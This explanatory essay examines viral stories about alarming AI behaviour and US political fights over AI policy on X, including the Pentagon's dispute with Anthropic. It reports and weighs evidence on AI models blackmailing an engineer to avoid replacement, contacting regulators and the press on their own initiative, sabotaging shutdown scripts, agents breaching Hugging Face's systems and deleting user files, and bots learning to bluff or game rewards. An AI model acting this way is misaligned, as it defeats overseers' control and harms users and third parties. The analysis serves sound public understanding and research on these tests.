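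Staff also say things that are bad for business. Axios reported in *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 in a thread about safety, and that a colleague put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. A theory that treats good news, bad news and Altman's request for lower expectations all as marketing can't be tested, though some critics would call even these statements a boast about the product.

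The argument that these hints are marketing is strongest for executives, who choose when to tease a product and have the most to gain. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Mocks Elon Musk's AGI Claim to His Face* that Elon Musk put the chance of his company's Grok 5 reaching AGI at "10 percent and rising", and that an OpenAI researcher mocked him for it. Sincerity is more plausible for researchers, but many of them own shares and work among people with the same expectations, and their sincere claims can still be wrong.

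Little is public about what AI companies allow their employees to post, but more is known about what OpenAI once demanded of people who left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described an exit agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. According to Piper's account, reproduced by Willison, anyone who refused to sign could lose shares probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism after the report. In June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories offered few details.

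Such agreements can make a sincere post as vague as an advertisement, because employees may be allowed to say that an unreleased model excites or frightens them but not to describe what it did.

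## Viral claims about alarming AI behaviour, and what became of them

Seven stories about alarming AI behaviour spread widely between 2017 and early 2026. Readers can rarely check hints from inside an AI company, but stories like these are easier to check because somebody usually ran the system and kept a record.

| Year | The claim as it spread | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Facebook panicked and shut down bots that had invented a secret language | Fabricated, as to the panic | Researchers wanted bots that used English, so they changed them |
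| 2022 | Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient | Real, but partly human-made | An engineer asked leading questions and joined several chats together |
| 2023 | Bing's chatbot threatened users and declared its love for one | Accurate | Microsoft confirmed the problem and shortened conversations |
| 2023 | An air force drone killed its operator in a simulation | Never run | A colonel described a thought experiment as if it were a test |
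| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer and reported users | Real, in contrived tests | The people and companies involved were fictional |
| 2025 | OpenAI's o3 refused to be shut down | Real, in a contrived test | It disabled a shutdown script to finish some maths problems |
| 2026 | AI agents on Moltbook founded a religion and plotted against humanity | Real, but largely human-made | People prompted many of the agents, and some screenshots were fake |

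### Facebook's bots, 2017

In June 2017 Facebook researchers published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper on teaching chatbots to bargain over a few objects. The bots first learned from human negotiations, then practised against each other. They earned points for good deals, whether or not they used proper English, and in some runs they drifted into repetitive strings of words.

Weeks later this became "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language", one of several viral headlines collected in The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017). The Independent quoted the Facebook researcher Mike Lewis on the actual reason for ending the chats: "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". Another Facebook researcher, Dhruv Batra, objected even to the words "shut down". According to Sneha's *How The Story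 Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (2017), he explained that the team had reprogrammed the bots to stick to English.

The bots had also learned to feign interest in an object so that giving it up later would look like a sacrifice. The headlines were about the secret language, but this result was arguably more worrying because nobody had told the bots to bluff.

### LaMDA and Sydney

In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Google engineer Blake Lemoine believed the company's unreleased chatbot, LaMDA, was sentient. Lemoine tweeted a link to a transcript and called it a discussion with "one of my coworkers". In it, LaMDA compared being turned off to death.

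The transcript called for caution because Lemoine and a collaborator had joined several sessions into one and edited their own questions, though not LaMDA's answers. One question assumed that LaMDA was sentient and asked whether it would like more people at Google to know. Google said that its ethicists and technologists had found no evidence for Lemoine's claim, and dismissed him in July. The writer Janelle Shane got GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to describe what it was like to be a squirrel, which showed how little a fluent first-person answer proves. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote that they had warned Google that people would mistake this kind of fluency for sentience.

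Eight months later, some Twitter users were similarly sceptical when testers of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot posted screenshots of it insulting people, insisting that the year was 2022 and calling itself Sydney. Users also extracted what appeared to be its secret instructions. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that these were genuine, though doubt had been reasonable because a chatbot can make up such a document.

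The New York Times then published Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with the chatbot. Roose had invited some of its dark talk by asking about its "shadow self". But it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife without being asked, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to talk about something else. Microsoft acknowledged that long conversations could confuse the system and limited them to five questions. The posts about Sydney mostly reported accurately what a real product had written to its users, but they were not evidence that it felt love or anger.

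### The drone that killed nobody

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that when its operator told it to spare some of the sites, it killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, he said, it attacked the communication tower the operator was using.

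The society published Hamilton's remarks in a report on the conference, and a screenshot of it spread on Twitter, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

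People on Twitter were repeating what a senior officer appeared to have said, as published by a respectable society. The War Zone, which had likened the anecdote to the *Terminator* films, added the correction to its article. The claim also spread on Instagram, and PolitiFact debunked it.

Hamilton still thought the outcome plausible, and some people who mocked the story went too far in treating the idea itself as absurd. Learning systems do find unintended ways to score points. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets because that scored more than finishing the race. But neither this example nor Hamilton's story is evidence of how a military drone would behave.

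### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card, a long report on how the model behaved in tests. In one test that became famous, Anthropic's researchers made the model an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

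The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement had different values. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The researchers had removed those options from this test, so the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

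Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned that the emails were fictional. Shorter versions reported the blackmail but left out most of the set-up. A rate of 84 percent in one artificial situation doesn't show how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often a similar situation would arise. The system card described such extreme acts as "rare and difficult to elicit" overall, but more common than in earlier models.

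The model's reporting of users caused more anger on X. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, announced the test results in a thread of 34 posts. In one he warned people to be careful about telling Opus to "be bold" or "take initiative" when it had access to real-world tools. In the next he wrote that if Opus thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press, contact regulators, try to lock the user out of the relevant systems, or all of these.

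The second post omitted the condition in the first, and people shared it without the first. According to VentureBeat, one start-up founder wrote that Claude would "CALL THE POLICE or LOCK YOU OUT OF YOUR COMPUTER" if it detected anything illegal. This version replaced regulators with the police and a faked drug trial with any crime, and it left out the warning about instructions. Another founder asked Anthropic's staff whether they had lost their minds. A developer raised a more substantial objection, pointing out that models sometimes mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones and so might report innocent people.

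Bowman deleted the post the same day, saying people were taking it out of context. In a replacement post, he described an "unusual but not super exotic" style of instruction combined with unlimited access to tools, and added, "This isn't a new Claude feature and it's not possible in normal usage." VentureBeat withdrew its own use of the word "feature" but kept its phrase "ratting mode", and reported that the clarification did not satisfy the critics.

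The clarification that this was "not possible in normal usage" overcorrected somewhat. In the system card's main example, a simulated drug company had told the model to "act boldly in service of your values", and the model emailed regulators and a news organisation about fraud. The card called these instructions only "moderately leading" and reported similar but less extreme actions after subtler ones. It advised users to be cautious with such wording. A business could easily tell an AI agent to take initiative, though few gave their agents such free access to email.

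Many critics also assumed that only Anthropic's models had the problem. *Claude 4 You* (thezvi) reports that users who tried similar scenarios on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and xAI's Grok-3-mini got much the same result. The post quotes David Manheim, who compared Anthropic to the only car company that publishes how many people its cars kill. Such a company would look the most dangerous but have the clearest incentive to improve. In June Anthropic reported that other companies' models also blackmailed people in its tests. Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers' admission that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". Goldman (2025) argued in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that the public needs to hear about such results and understand what they mean.

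A year later Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attributed the blackmail largely to a gap in training. Nearly all of the model's safety training had consisted of conversations in which it had no email or other tools. In an unfamiliar situation, it relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, and continued the scenario like a dramatic story. Misconduct was more common when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude.

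Those who had dismissed the blackmail as role-playing were therefore partly right, but a model that plays a villain while connected to an email account can still do harm. The researchers tried to correct such behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4, a related model, on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, but the average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3 percent.

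A near-zero score on the blackmail test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but Anthropic had trained the model on similar scenarios. In situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

### OpenAI's o3 and the shutdown script

Two days after Opus 4 appeared, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, posted on X that o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. The models in the experiment were solving simple maths problems when a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* that o3 disabled the mechanism 7 times in its first 100 runs with the instruction to allow shutdown, and 79 times without that instruction.

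Both figures are striking, but only the 7 runs show disobedience, because in the 79 nobody had told o3 that shutdown was acceptable. A result of 7 in 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 14 percent.

Some commenters thought the models were simply confused, because they could not both finish the problems and accept shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this explanation on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each set of instructions. It counted a run as compliant only if the model accepted shutdown immediately.

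| What Gemini was told | Accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Complete the problems; nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied fully when given the clearer instructions. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the test was little evidence of a drive to survive and better evidence of the risk of accidents when instructions conflict.

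Palisade's team had also tried clear instructions, with different results. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47 percent of runs after being told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) expanded the experiments to more than 100,000 runs on thirteen models. The highest rate of interference despite an explicit instruction was 97 percent. Google DeepMind also tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own. Confusion therefore explains much of the behaviour, but a model is hard to rely on if it obeys only some versions of a plain instruction.

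Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* suggested in its headline that models might be developing a "survival drive". Palisade had considered this a possible explanation for the refusals and found some support for it, since models resisted shutdown more when told they would "never run again". But its researchers noted that such a prompt was unrealistic, and wrote in July 2025 that current models posed "no significant threat".

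Safety advocates had a better argument than the one in the headline. In the discussion beneath Google DeepMind's post, one reader pointed out that an AI can resist shutdown because it works out that being switched off would stop it finishing its task, even if it doesn't value its own life. Nearly any task gives it that reason, and instructions can override the reason in a test without removing it. One of the post's defenders replied that the behaviour was a narrow response to one task and that the experiment provided no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

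### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum open only to AI agents, launched on 28 January 2026. Agents are programs that use an AI model to take actions, such as reading and writing posts. Within days, screenshots showed agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called the forum "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI starts to improve beyond human control. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was also impressed.

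*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts corrections from several sources. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents. 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent. Harlan Stewart found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Stewart, a safety advocate, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and the story he helped debunk had seemed to support his own side.

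Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. Agents left alone became active at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas people could prompt them at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give a score of 0, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give about 1.1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of autonomy and scores above 1 as signs of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 percent scored below 0.5 and 55 percent scored above 1. None of the six viral phenomena that Li examined began with a clearly autonomous agent.

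But timing can't show who chose the words. A person can write an agent's instructions once and then let it post on schedule, and an agent left alone may post irregularly for technical reasons. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), another early study, cautioned that public posts alone cannot show how much of the behaviour was prompted and how much was autonomous. The timing data therefore don't fully support Li's claim that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", though the faked screenshots and open database add support.

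The AI agents on Moltbook also didn't form much of a society. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and found that only 3.3 percent of interactions were returned, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. About 65 percent of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered. Still, tens of thousands of agents did read and answer one another's posts, so Moltbook was not a hoax.

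### When the damage was real

After Opus 4 and o3, "it was only a test" became a common reply to alarming stories about AI. The reply was a fair answer to claims that those models were already attacking people, but it became much less reliable in 2026, when AI agents were doing more work on real computer systems.

In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach the next day. In August it and two independent firms published technical reports on the attack. Forlini (2026) covered them in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-written summary, listed a breach at a second company, Modal, but noted that no agents had left OpenAI's network. "Escaped" therefore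 meant that agents running on OpenAI's computers had reached other companies' systems, not that a model had copied itself elsewhere, a distinction easily lost in a short post.

Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, a second incident that the company did not disclose until others had. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI then wrote on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, but the wiki edits as another example of misbehaviour it had already described in its research.

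By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. These show that agents also misbehave outside tests set in fictional companies, but they do not show how often, because the count depends on what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, and on how much work its agents did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which excludes tests designed to provoke misconduct. METR believes most of these incidents happened in real use. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24.

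AI can cause real damage without anything like scheming. Developers reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Misread instructions could explain this, as they explained some of o3's behaviour.

### How far corrections travel

Studies of Community Notes cover posts on all subjects, so applying their findings to AI stories is an inference. The main weakness of notes is that they are slow. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) followed 237,677 posts and found that, on average, those with a displayed note received half of the reposts from their first 36 hours within 6.25 hours.

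*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites two seemingly contradictory findings by the same researchers. One is that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61 percent on average, and the other is that they had no effect on engagement with misinformation. Delays before notes appear may explain much of the difference. If the rate of reposting halves every 6.25 hours, three quarters of reposts happen in the first 12.5 hours. A note that appeared then and cut the remaining reposts by 61 percent would reduce the total by only about 15 percent.

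*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compared posts that received notes with combinations of similar posts that did not, checking their figures every five minutes, and found that notes reduced engagement. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review of the research, reports that notes also make authors more likely to delete misleading posts. It adds that notes can provoke angrier replies and draw attention to the posts they correct, sometimes bringing the author more followers.

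A quick Community Note would have suited the drone story, because whether the Air Force had run the simulation was a simple question of fact. The blackmail story is harder to correct. "Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced" accurately describes the test and can mislead readers only by what it omits. Contributors who disagree about the danger of AI may also disagree about whether the omission matters.

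Four questions separate most of these cases, and a reader can ask them before sharing the next one:

- **Who prompted it?** A complete transcript shows whether the model raised the subject or a person did. A screenshot of one answer cannot, and for an agent's post the reader also needs to know who wrote its standing instructions.
- **How many runs were there, and in how many did it happen?** One example shows that something is possible. A rate requires the number of attempts, including those in which nothing interesting happened.
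- **What instructions did the model have?** The exact wording matters, as do the tools and choices available to the model. It also helps to know whether the behaviour persisted when somebody changed the wording.
- **What was real?** The engineer in the blackmail test did not exist, but Hugging Face did. An incident can begin in a test and still damage somebody else's systems.

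## January 2025 to August 2026: US officials argue AI policy on X

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) warned that discussion of AI causing human extinction could become politicised, with arguments "tightly linked with one or more political ideologies". They raised this as a possibility and did not predict it. Their example was climate change, on which Americans' beliefs already depended heavily on party. They also cited research suggesting that climate scientists may understate risks for fear of seeming alarmist. Politicisation was one of several ways they listed in which people might lose the ability to talk sensibly about extinction from AI. Too many false alarms could also make every warning sound hysterical, or the subject could come to seem like science fiction.

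Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host, became the White House's lead on AI and argued for its policies on X, often in reply to critics. By early 2026, cabinet members were also announcing decisions on X. Readers could not always tell whether an official's post was an opinion, a threat or an order.

### The attempts to block state laws

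Congress had passed no general law on AI, so states were writing their own. People who wanted to block the state laws argued that fifty sets of rules would burden developers, especially small ones, and help China catch up. Opponents replied that blocking these laws without a federal law to replace them would leave almost no rules.

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote on X that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. The bill had passed by 215 votes to 214, so a no vote from her could have defeated it. Ted Lieu and other Democrats replied that members should read bills before voting on them.

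Senators changed the clause so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, opposed the clause, and Bannon used his podcast *War Room* to urge listeners to call their senators. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders opposing it. Ted Cruz, the clause's main sponsor, agreed on a shorter version with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, but she withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Greene's post made the clause better known, but it was one of many pressures on the Senate to remove it.

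Republican leaders tried and failed that autumn to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. On 8 December Trump announced on his own platform, Truth Social, that he would sign an executive order instead. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, objected on X that an executive order could not override state laws, although Congress could. Sacks defended the plan in a long post the same day and said it would not affect state laws protecting children.

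Trump signed the order on 11 December, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that had them. DeSantis was right that the order did not itself cancel any state law. Sacks's argument with the critics had focused more on the effects of policy than his dispute with Anthropic two months earlier.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

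On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade, but with AI, Clark said, we turn on the light and find real creatures. He said he was optimistic about what the technology would do but also "deeply afraid", because AI systems behaved in ways their makers could not fully explain and were starting to help build their successors.

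Sacks quoted Clark's post on X the next day and wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, thought the post intensified a frustration that had been building for months.

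The speech itself contained little evidence for Sacks's charge. Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, users' mental health and models that misbehave. He did not propose licences or name any state law. He did say that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which fits Sacks's suspicion. But most of the evidence for the charge was in Anthropic's positions on legislation. The company had opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, and in September it had endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

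SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture, because its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which include Anthropic but not most start-ups. One company also cannot have been principally responsible for the states' activity, since legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them about deepfakes, hiring or chatbots for children. It is easier to defend the narrower charge that Anthropic's warnings helped create demand for laws it could afford to obey. That could be true even if Clark was sincere, as Yann LeCun had argued about other companies in 2023.

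Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a large Democratic donor, then defended the company, which probably did not improve its relations with the White House. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Dario Amodei also rebutted the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. No policy changed as a direct result, and the government kept using Anthropic's models.

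Clark had written the speech for people who already took the danger seriously. In his quote post, Sacks presented it to his followers as evidence of a scheme. People then argued about Anthropic's motives and hardly discussed whether AI systems were becoming harder to understand.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks has also portrayed alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. The phrase adapts "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's name for the shared interest of generals and arms makers in military spending. Applied to AI, it suggests that donors, non-profits and researchers keep one another in business by predicting disaster.

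The network does link Anthropic, its funders and former Biden officials. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run the AI safety funder Coefficient Giving. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic also hired Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. People in this network often fund, employ and cite one another, so when ten organisations make the same argument, they may not have reached it independently.

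The phrase leaves out the other side's money. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. Coefficient Giving has given about $530 million since 2016, or roughly $53 million a year. Both sides appear well funded, though much of the philanthropic money went to research and the political money went to elections. Sacks's firm also invests in the kind of start-ups he said Anthropic was harming.

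It also leaves out people such as Hinton and Bannon, whose warnings can't be attributed to such a donor. Bannon, who has no evident connection to effective altruism, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the argument moved from rules for AI companies to the government's right to use what it buys. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and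 allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about ordinary Americans.

The Pentagon also had a serious argument, which was that elected governments decide how to fight wars within the law and that a commander cannot easily plan around a supplier's moral objections. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026) argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier which reserves control over lawful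 military uses creates "operational uncertainty".

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use a wartime production law to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use even though the second implied that the military needed it. Amodei said in a statement on the 26th that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. In response, Michael called him a liar on X and accused him of wanting personal control over the military.

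The table shows what the officials announced in public and what they were doing on paper.

| Date in 2026 | In public | On paper |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency on Truth Social to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces further penalties on X | Agencies start to cut off access |
| 2 March | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announces on X that his department is dropping Anthropic | Michael completes a four-page memo explaining the risk |
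| 3 March | | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
| 4 March | | Anthropic receives the letter; Michael emails Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here" |

Trump posted at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth followed a little over an hour later with a post about "arrogance and betrayal" and Anthropic's "defective altruism". He ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also wrote that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", and that the decision was final. Read literally, the ban on commercial activity barred a company that made army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

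Anthropic sued on 9 March. The law Hegseth used defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. In his memo, Michael raised the possibility that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that, once the military had installed a model, the company could neither access it nor see what the military asked it. The government did not rebut this evidence. Its lawyers then argued that the real danger was that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version.

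Lin suspended the penalties on 26 March. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She found Michael's email of 4 March hard to reconcile with his memo from two days earlier, in which he called the company an unacceptable threat. Officials may have been using the designation to bargain, but in that case it was not a protection against sabotage.

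Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under another procurement law, and challenges to that designation go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April the court refused to suspend it while considering the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 3 September, a week after Lin's ruling, Michael posted that "Anthropic is still a designated Supply Chain Risk," the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported. He was correct because the second designation was still in force, but readers who knew only of Lin's ruling might have thought he was defying it.

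On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

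### Was Hegseth's post an order?

At a hearing in March, Lin asked whether Hegseth's ban on contractors had "no legal effect at all". "Correct," said Eric Hamilton, the government's lawyer, according to Law & Crime. Hamilton said Hegseth's post only announced that the department would act, and that contractors' obligations came from the formal designation. He also said he knew of no law that would let the Pentagon stop contractors from using a company's products for unrelated work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge suggests Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ label is ‘punishing’ Anthropic*.

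Lin disagreed in August. American courts can review a "final agency action", a decision that completes an agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. She held that the ban met both conditions because Hegseth ran the department, had called the decision final in his post, and had told companies what they could no longer do. The Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by giving future contracts to firms that complied. Hegseth had never withdrawn it, and the government's lawyers had refused to agree to an order blocking it. Lin compared the post to a press release about pesticide research that an earlier court had treated as a binding rule.

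Her reasoning does not make every official's post an order. Sacks's accusation against Anthropic, for example, did not tell anyone to do anything. Lin also left open whether the other half of Hegseth's post, which directed his own department to make the designation, was a final action by itself, calling it "a close call". Officials have also treated posts as formal statements. When Fox News asked the War Department for comment on the case, the department referred the network to a social media post by the acting attorney general.

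### What posting changed

Posting sped up the dispute. On the day of Trump's post, the government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the agency that buys technology for other departments suspended it. In a State Department message, staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Agencies would presumably have obeyed a presidential memo too, but somebody would normally have written down the reasons before it was issued. In this case, Michael finished his account of the risk three days after the posts.

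The posts also reached businesses faster than a procurement notice would have. Law firms warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Companies had to guess from a few sentences on X what was required of them, and leaving Anthropic was the cautious choice.

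Officials found it harder to back down in public, though they continued to do so in private. Michael was exchanging draft contracts with Amodei while his department was calling Anthropic a threat. In April, White House officials held what Anthropic called productive talks with Amodei about using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity. But Hegseth could not easily withdraw a post that called his decision final. Greene had reversed herself on X the year before, but she could blame a bill that few members had read in full.

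The posts also hurt the government's case in court. Before the March hearing, four legal experts told Breaking Defense (2026) that officials' public attacks could undercut what might have been a strong case. Lin then quoted the remarks about arrogance and ideology as evidence of motive. She wrote that announcing the punishment before starting the formal process made little sense unless the aim was to make an example of the company. The government still won in the appeals court, so such posts do not necessarily lose a case.

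### Did the split follow party?

Opinion on state AI laws did not split along party lines. Nearly every senator in both parties voted to remove the clause that would have paused those laws, while Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, supported a pause. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that the federal government test advanced AI systems before companies release them. Bannon has been as hostile to the AI industry as most Democrats. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" and dangerous.

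Anthropic's supporters in court were politically mixed too. The libertarian Cato Institute and Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology industry group, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Clearinghouse also lists retired military officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI plan. But these supporters were defending a company's right to criticise the government and keep its contracts, and many of them may think the idea of extinction from AI is nonsense.

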